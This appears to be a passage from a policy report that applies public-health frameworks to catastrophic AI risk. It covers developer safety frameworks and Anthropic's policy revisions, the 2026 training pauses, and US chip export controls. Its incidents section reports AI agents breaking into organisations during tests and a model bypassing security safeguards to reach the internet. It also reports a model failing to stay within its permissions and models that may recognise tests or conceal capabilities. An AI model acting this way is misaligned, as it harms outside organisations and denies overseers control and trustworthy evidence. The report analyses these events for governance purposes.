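Both schemes correspond roughly to the stages of prevention. The rows of the Haddon matrix do too, according to *A Systematic Analytic Approach to Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning*.

| Stage of prevention | Haddon's phase | Scheme of Bernardi and colleagues | China's emergency phases |
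|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Before | Avoidance | Prevention and preparedness |
| Secondary | During | Defence | Monitoring and early warning; response and rescue |
| Tertiary | After | Remedy | Recovery and reconstruction |

The match depends on what counts as the disease, a difficulty that doctors also have with high blood pressure. Defence is secondary prevention if the disease is the dangerous use, because it catches that use early, but a defence that blocks an attack is primary prevention if the disease is the harm. Tests for dangerous capabilities are also hard to place. They belong to the monitoring phase, but they can reveal a danger before anyone has misused the model, as a blood pressure check can reveal a risk before a stroke. The last row fits worst, because tertiary prevention looks after patients, whereas the recovery measures that Zhang and colleagues list are all meant to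 improve the handling of the next emergency and do not help the victims of the last one.

### A Haddon matrix for misuse in biology

Planners have applied Haddon's matrix to bioterrorism, SARS and pandemic influenza (*General Practice and Pandemic Influenza*), and they can rename its columns to suit the subject (*Applying the Haddon Matrix to Frontline Care Preparedness and Response*). The version below is an illustration made for this report. It covers a person who seeks an AI model's help to build a biological weapon, and it includes only general measures. The "event" is the attempt, from the first request for help until the attacker releases something, gives up or is caught.

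| Phase | Model | User | Developer | Wider setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | Removing dangerous knowledge of virology | Criminal penalties that deter attackers | Tests for dangerous capabilities, with safeguards planned for each threshold | Registration of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens |
| During the attempt | Refusals; filters on requests and answers | Suspension of the attacker's account | Continuous monitoring of queries | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
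| After the attempt | Repair of the safeguards that failed | Investigation and prosecution | Prompt report to the authorities; blameless investigation | Disease surveillance, vaccines and treatment |

Most entries for model, user and developer come from Bernardi and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues, while those for the wider setting are standard biosecurity and public health measures. Some of these measures are already law. California's SB 53, for instance, gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Others have drawbacks even when they work. Removing a model's knowledge of virology also hinders students and the scientists who fight disease.

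Criminal law appears in two cells. Bernardi and colleagues explain that a penalty has its main effect early, by making people afraid to try, although it seems to act late. It will do little to deter an attacker who expects to die or escape.

The matrix is most useful for showing what changes with an open-weight model, whose developer cannot monitor queries, suspend accounts or repair the copies other people hold. Small teams can cheaply strip out many of the safeguards, though Bernardi and colleagues think knowledge removed from a model is harder to restore. Most of the model, user and developer entries for during the attempt therefore disappear, and much more depends on the wider setting. DNA screening works whichever model the attacker used, or if they used none, like Baker and Haddon's guardrail, which protects a driver whatever made the car leave the road. Screening fails if the attacker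 finds a supplier that doesn't screen.

A full matrix can also make protection look stronger than it is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares layers of AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together can greatly reduce infections although none is fully effective alone. But layers multiply protection only if they fail independently. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If a single weakness defeats all three, they fail together one time in ten, and the second and third add nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises this problem for methods of making AI safe, while accepting that no single method is reliable enough for catastrophic risks. In the matrix, one company runs most of the safeguards listed under model and developer, and it also suspends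 accounts. A developer in a hurry could neglect all of these at once. DNA suppliers and hospitals don't share that pressure, so their measures are more likely to hold when the developer's fail.

### No established model of levels

As of early December 2026, research on frontier AI has no established counterpart to the social-ecological model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* comes closest. In it, Chin traces the causal path to harm for six catastrophic risks and finds that many of them lie outside model developers' control. Chin concludes that acting upstream is necessary but insufficient, and that risk management has to cover every level of the AI value chain. Chin adds that society-level measures need more research.

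*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) sorts the dangers by cause into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. These categories don't settle where to act, since a government might try to slow a race with chip controls, liability or a treaty. Companies in other industries have long used formal risk management, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that its use in frontier AI is still comparatively limited.

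Even without an agreed model, public health offers two useful habits. The first is to consider many actors. A developer's safety framework covers what that developer does, while the biology matrix also includes DNA suppliers, courts and hospitals. The second is to look for the causes of causes, as Rose did with illness. In AI, why one model helped one attacker is a different question from why companies release models with weak safeguards. Competition may explain why companies do this, even if its effect is hard to detect in any single case.

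*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) criticises an early Anthropic policy for defining catastrophes as events "directly caused by an AI model", because this leaves out harm to which a model only contributes. It also warns that a family of models, each below the threshold for catastrophic risk, might together exceed it. Similarly, Rose's figures on Down's syndrome show that low-risk mothers had most of the affected babies.

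### The missing data

Public health researchers could tell whether measures against smoking and car crashes worked by counting deaths. No AI incident on record has killed tens of thousands of people, so researchers have no outcomes to compare when judging measures against catastrophic AI risk.

The absence of a catastrophe so far proves little about the risk. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its probability per trial is below roughly 3/*n*. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues requires a yearly probability below one in ten million. To show this from experience alone, a developer would need about 30 million system-years without a catastrophe. Four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT, too few for the approximation to hold, and the exact calculation rules out only a yearly probability above about 53 per cent.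 Even that assumes that the risk stayed constant while the models improved.

Control groups are missing too. Researchers could compare Needham with nearby towns that had not raised their tobacco age, but Parikh and colleagues point out that a single AI model update can change the exposure of millions of people wherever they live. They hope to learn from natural experiments, in which one country changes its rules and another does not. This could work for depression or misinformation but would probably fail for catastrophe, because a Californian law that made a model safer would also protect people in Nevada, and an engineered pandemic would spread to both states. Comparing the states might show no difference even if the law had worked perfectly.

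There is no agreed measure of exposure to AI comparable to cigarettes per day. Parikh and colleagues propose recording which AI tools people can access, which they use, how intensively, for what purpose and how dependent they are on them. In a survey of 1,163 American adults that they cite, 57 per cent used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. But a country's exposure to catastrophe may depend much more on a handful of attackers, or on one badly contained system, than on how many people use chatbots. Legislators instead use training compute, which describes the product rather than anyone's exposure to it. The lack of a measure also affects everyday harm, and Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes.

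Health agencies spot outbreaks through surveillance, the routine collection of reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies this approach to AI incidents, which could include near misses long before any catastrophe. Existing records are patchy, however. Tempest-Walters notes that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports and voluntary submissions, so it contains only failures that somebody noticed. A rise in the count could mean more failures, more users or more journalists. Bernardi and colleagues add that AI often contributes to harm far less directly than smoking does, so people may notice a harm without realising that AI played a part.

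Researchers can also measure something short of the final outcome, as they did when they counted how many drivers wore seat belts. Human uplift studies test how much a model helps people with a dangerous task beyond what other tools already offer, so they can include a control group. This makes them some of the best available evidence on misuse. They cannot show how many people would attempt an attack, or whether the attackers would get past the DNA suppliers. Substitute measures can also mislead, as the tar readings of "light" cigarettes did.

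AI companies hold much of the information that would help. Governments require pharmaceutical companies to keep monitoring their drugs after approval, but AI developers can keep their usage records private. Parikh and colleagues want the law to require developers to share data with independent researchers, under rules that protect users' privacy.

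## Developer safety practices and the case of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The main measure at the developer level is the safety framework, and twelve companies have published one. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In it, the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI held back some of their work anyway.

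### How a safety framework works

Companies give these documents different names. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, but the procedure is much the same:

1. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold, the level of that capability at which its existing safeguards would no longer be enough.
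3. It tests each new model to see whether the model has reached the threshold or is close to it.
4. If so, it applies stronger safeguards.
5. Its managers decide whether to release the model, restrict it, hold it back or stop training it.
6. It reports what it found and did.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes two main kinds of safeguard. Containment measures prevent people from stealing a model and stop the model from copying itself out of the company's computers. Deployment measures, such as filters on questions and answers, prevent customers from misusing the model. If neither is sufficient, the developer needs positive evidence that the model is safe, perhaps presented as a safety case.

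Anthropic went through these steps with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its tests neither established nor ruled out that the model had this ability. Anthropic released the model with the stricter safeguards it had prepared for that threshold. These included filters aimed at such weapons and tighter security around the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run.

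Tests will often leave doubt about a model's capabilities and behaviour. Stelling and colleagues warn that an advanced model might conceal what it can do. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If so, good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

A threshold should also correspond to some amount of risk. Stelling and colleagues want each developer to state the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with such a limit, one in ten million per year. A developer that names no limit still accepts some risk whenever it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't tell how much or whether it has risen.

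### From a promise to pause to a promise to report

The first RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required higher levels for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025. The third revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

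Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's main reason, GovAI explains, was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on all frontier developers, and that the company would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what it will do itself. Anthropic now commits mainly to setting goals and reporting. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned safety work and regular Risk Reports on its models, and arranges outside reviews of some of those reports. It keeps only part of its promise to pause, in an appendix on competitors. Anthropic will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk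 is contained, but only while it has a significant lead over other developers.

Such leads are small; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The duty to delay may therefore lapse quickly or never arise. It is weakest in a close race, when developers have the most reason to hurry.

In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a roadmap goal of building an internal method for bypassing its own filters on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders who had tried to bypass the filters for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target date. The goal was specific and had a deadline and a comparison group, which is more than most promises in frameworks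 offer. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

The August Risk Report covers much harder questions. In it, Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, questioned the company's methods for such reports but agreed that the risk was low.

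Anthropic issued versions 3.1 to 3.4 of the policy between April and July 2026. The August report describes updated thresholds for two of the most serious dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. In November, Anthropic activated part of the policy shortly before its stock market listing, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

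Critics focus on the promise Anthropic dropped. In an exchange with Amodei recounted by thezvi, Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, accused Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objected that the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to satisfy California's law, has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei responded by listing choices that had disadvantaged Anthropic, such as delaying a model called Mythos and filtering biology questions very strictly.

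Both men have a point. Anthropic's record includes real sacrifices, and a promise that the company would have broken under pressure was worth less than it appeared. But past sacrifices can't replace a commitment, which lets regulators and rivals know beforehand what a company will do and object when it does something else. Some supporters of frameworks never expected the promises to be unbreakable. They hoped that once several companies had adopted a safeguard, legislators would find it easier to require it of everyone. This hope has partly come true, since California and the European Union now require frontier developers to have frameworks or accept them as evidence of compliance.

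### What twelve frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, who work or have worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored all twelve published frameworks in December 2025. They turned established practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria on how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. They scored each company on each criterion and gave supporting quotations and their reasons.

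The scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent, three times the median. This is the score a company would get by adopting the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion.

| Area of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
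| Treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The peer ceiling is the more useful figure because it helps test the excuse that AI is too new for proper risk management. That excuse is somewhat plausible for risk analysis, where even the best practices combined score only 39 per cent, but much less so for governance, because companies in other industries appointed risk officers and internal auditors long ago. Yet seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero.

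The wording of the frameworks leaves companies a great deal of freedom. Most companies say they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or will take them "as appropriate", and often do not specify who makes the final decision. Several measure risk against what competitors have already released, so one careless release could lower the standard for the rest. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

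These scores measure companies' documents, so a company could score well for a thorough framework that it ignores, or badly despite taking precautions that it never wrote down. Stelling and colleagues say they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involved judgement. The criteria follow a model of risk management by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, and others, so another group might have weighted them differently. Anthropic's score also predates version 3.0. These limits would not easily turn 18 per cent into a strong result. Vague wording is a problem for outsiders whatever a company does in private, because nobody can show that it has broken a promise to consider something.

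### Changes that companies do not announce

A framework can also change after publication. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable public version of the twelve frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each revision, Zhu compared the old and new wording and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, moved, removed or added each commitment. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strong the duty was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result.

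Zhu then checked whether companies' own accounts of their revisions disclosed each material change. For 64 per cent of material changes (95 per cent confidence interval 59 to 69), the accounts left out the change or its direction. They mentioned 34 per cent of all material changes only vaguely and omitted 30 per cent entirely.

Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. By the strict standard, companies did not mention 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Weakenings went unmentioned more often in seven of the eight revisions that allowed the comparison. This misleads readers, though possibly without intent, since a company announcing a new policy naturally talks about its improvements.

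Some weakening may be reasonable. For example, a company might drop a test because models have outgrown it. Stelling and colleagues noticed in their own study that outsiders can't distinguish adaptation from retreat without a list of changes and the reasons for them.

Anthropic is more open than most developers about changes to its safety policy. It has published a marked-up copy of every RSP revision since version 2.2, so its withdrawal of the pledge to pause was public. Zhu checked the change from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that the copy marked all five material changes. Anthropic has been less open about its compliance framework. The framework's list of changes covers four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from public view. xAI did not describe the changes in any of its four revisions. Zhu also found nine cases in which companies replaced a file with different text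 under the same label or web address.

A system built on Anthropic's Claude did the study's first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. The repeat runs that tested reliability also used AI models, and no human coded the documents independently of Zhu. Zhu's review changed 56 judgements about whether a company had announced a change, mostly from silent to partly announced. This lowers the lenient figure but not the strict one, which counts both categories as silent. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution, but the nine replaced files and xAI's missing accounts don't depend on anyone's coding.

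### When developers held back

Scores for a company's documents are weak evidence of what it will do when one of its models frightens staff. Several models did so in 2026, and the companies' responses are better evidence.

In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on the latest models it was preparing for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports a two-week pause, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

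After the Hugging Face breach became public, Anthropic reviewed records of 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

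According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry attributed these pauses to an open letter on pacing the frontier, which both companies had endorsed. The letter may have contributed to the pauses, but both companies had also just learned that their models had attacked outsiders.

OpenAI stopped work again in September. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI halted the affected training run, then announced a wider pause covering other training and evaluation of its most capable models and their use of tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites, so more than one event may have triggered it. On 28 September news came that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra,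 planned for release in October. The company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions.

| When (2026) | Company | Trigger | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Breach of Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning before release | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Break-ins at three organisations | External cybersecurity tests; riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments |
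| September | OpenAI | Unauthorised internet access by a model in training | Most work on its most capable models | Until confident in new safeguards; no date set |
| September | OpenAI | Poor results in internal tests | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; no new date set |
| November | Anthropic | No incident, according to the company | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks |

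The shelved release is the best example in this list of developer safety practices working. Tests revealed a problem, researchers objected and the company gave up a planned product before the public could use it, which is how a safety framework should work. The August pauses came too late to protect the organisations that the models had already attacked. In Haddon's matrix they were post-event measures, though they may have prevented another attack.

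Outsiders also can't count on hearing about every incident promptly. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

### The statements of 30 November

Anthropic announced its longest delay on 30 November 2026, eleven days after its stock market debut. It had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers now needed to slow down. According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted better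 security for the model's weights and better alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision.

Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that, besides the change in timetable, more than 100 employees were moving to safety projects, joining dozens of technical staff who had already moved. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It will now wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

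But the pause was partial. Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller research projects would continue and make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He also said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic's six-week training delay can be a long time in a race where companies are a few months apart, but it has a small effect on the company's overall pace. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that doubled pace lasted a year and the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, Anthropic would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as in a year at the old pace. The value of the delay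 therefore depends much more on the safety work the company does in those weeks than on any lasting effect on speed.

A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. They would require safeguards before AI systems crossed each successive threshold, which resembles a safety framework for the whole industry. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports their argument that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was vastly beyond their understanding. OpenAI also said that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and asked for common standards so that companies that take more time over safety do not lose out to faster rivals.

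Amodei asked for legislation that would require companies to assess risks before they train a model, use it internally or sell it. He also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, independent evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and a power to block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", he wrote.

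### How much to leave to developers

Events in 2026 support Buhl and colleagues' point that developers know their own systems best. Only Anthropic could search its test runs for break-ins, and only OpenAI's researchers could see how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved before its release. Developers can also act fast. OpenAI halted a training run once it discovered that a model had escaped its restrictions, whereas the SAFE AI Act is still a draft. Finally, developers can retrain a model, filter its answers or keep it off the market themselves, while a court or an insurer can only give them reasons to do so.

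Amodei adds that good practice spreads. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. For example, Anthropic promised in September to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. But thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company appears to be granting full access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also points out that a company trying to lead by example has to stay near the front, which encourages others to race towards more powerful AI too.

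The record supports the argument that developers have the knowledge and speed to act on risk, but it gives much less support to the idea that they can also set the standard and judge whether they have met it. Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework of the twelve and still dropped its central promise when the promise became expensive to keep. Other companies made weaker commitments, and their revisions mostly weakened them further, often without a clear announcement. The pauses of 2026 were real and some were costly, but each company decided for itself when to stop and on what terms to resume, and neither could require a competitor to do the same.

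Anthropic's new waiting period gives some idea of what a developer will do alone. The company has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, but The Business Times reports that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

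## Compute supply and the case of US chip export controls

Anthropic and OpenAI could choose when to pause and resume training because they already had the chips. A government that doesn't want to depend on such choices can regulate the supply of computing power. The United States has done this since October 2022 by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its stated aim was national security, and nobody can tell whether the policy has made a catastrophe less likely. But four years of rules, loopholes and reversals show how well a government can control who gets compute.

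### Why chips are easier to control than code

Developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few firms make it.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, since copies cost almost nothing. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. The data centres that house the largest training runs are hard to hide, because they can cover several football fields and their builders need permits and a large power supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the size used to train GPT-4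 existed in 2023. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, but they have no good measure of a researcher's talent. A country cut off from the leading suppliers can't quickly replace them, because the machines that print the most advanced chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

These advantages have limits. Satellite images may miss an underground data centre, and they can't show whether the computers in a visible one are training a frontier model or doing other work. Officials need the owner's records to find out. Large numbers of chips matter most during training. A finished model can run on relatively few, and a thief can take a copy abroad. Sastry and colleagues therefore see compute mainly as a way to govern development, before copies spread.

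### From export licences to location checks

An export licence is the simplest tool. The seller needs the government's permission before a chip leaves the country, but the chip may later move somewhere else.

Location checks would address this. A trusted server sends the chip a signal, the chip signs a reply with a secret key held in its hardware, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Malaysia could confirm that a chip sold there is not in Beijing, but it could not identify who is using the chip. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location verification.

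Cloud companies are better placed to find out who is using a chip. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that they act as intermediaries between governments and developers by securing models, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. They would check customers' identities, add up the compute each customer uses and classify workloads. For instance, thousands of chips exchanging data continuously for weeks would suggest a large training run. None of this requires reading customers' data. But a customer can divide its work among several providers, and a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to report on it.

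Other proposals would limit large training runs through hardware. Chip makers could restrict how fast chips exchange data, so that nobody could combine thousands of them for a single run. Or the hardware could block a very large run until several parties had approved it. Sastry and colleagues describe both ideas as possibilities, disagree among themselves about which are desirable, and warn that some still need basic research.

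### How a compute threshold erodes

Compute thresholds, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP and California's 10^26, don't restrict the supply of chips. California's figure matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training runs above it until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend such figures as a first filter. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, when the model's behavior can't yet be tested, and regulators can then look more closely at the few models above the threshold.

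The filter weakens as developers learn to do more with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is nearly a threefold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year. Sixfold is a reasonable fast case because, although it lies just outside the interval, the data end before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

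| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Compute needed after two years for what once took 10^26 FLOP | Time until the same model needs only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Fourfold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

At the threefold rate, training a model in two years' time that is as capable as one just meeting the American threshold today will take an amount of compute near the European threshold. At the sixfold rate, it will take less than a third of the European threshold.

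OpenAI's GPT-4 and V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, fit the slower rate. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. V3 came out 21 months later and did better than the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. Its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the usual formula applied to its published size and training data, which is a third of the European threshold. GPT-4 took 6.4 times as much, which implies an improvement of roughly threefold a year. Not every developer will gain this much, because much of the measured progress comes from techniques that help mainly in very large models, as Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

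Training thresholds also leave out the compute used to run a model. Since 2024, developers have sold models that give better answers when they work on a problem for longer. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, estimated that for some tasks a developer could cut training compute about tenfold by using ten to a hundred times more compute on each answer. A model trained on 10^25 FLOP might then match one trained on 10^26 on those tasks, at least for a user who can pay for the extra compute. Chip restrictions don't have this gap, because running a model takes chips too.

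Lowering the threshold every year would keep up with efficiency gains, but it would also cover more and more small companies whose models are ordinary by then. The EU's approach is more flexible because the European Commission can change the threshold and can designate a particular model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold.

### Export controls, 2022 to 2026

American policy changed direction several times in its first three years, and suppliers adapted to each rule.

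| Date | What Washington did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for chips that exceeded limits on both speed and data exchange with other chips | Nvidia sold China the H800, a fast chip with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Replaced the limit on connections with measures of total processing power and power per area | Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20 |
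| January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world | The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | The administration reversed course in July |

The largest reversal concerned the H200, which has more than six times the rated processing power of the H20. Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions the Commerce Department adopted in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and importers paid a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the country.

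Few H200s reached China at first, even with US permission. An American official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, had restricted imports. In August it began to admit some deliveries case by case, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). Linked together and run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about five days. On 17 November Nvidia disclosed, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed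 chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in a single quarter.

For much of 2026, China itself set the tightest limit on legal sales of the H200 to Chinese buyers, so the small number of deliveries is poor evidence that American controls work.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about where chips go after export. Licensing also has weaknesses. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, an approved buyer whose listed offices were empty. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports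 to China* cites three people who say the official in charge of licensing pressed staff to speed up approvals.

Chinese companies could also legally get round the controls by renting American chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the customer receives no hardware or software. The November 2026 rule changes this.

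Under the rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere abroad will give a company from China or another restricted country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of computing power. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 such chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations and about a year to perform 10^25. The limit is low enough to prevent frontier training by this route, if companies obey it. It is less effective at stopping companies from running models. The rule adds up computing power across data centres that share work, but a company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers and run a separate copy of a model with each.

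National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the duty continues after delivery. If a foreign data centre later serves a restricted customer above the limit, it needs authorisation for chips it already owns. Existing providers have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence, or until mid-February 2027 if the rule took effect on 19 November as planned. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports.

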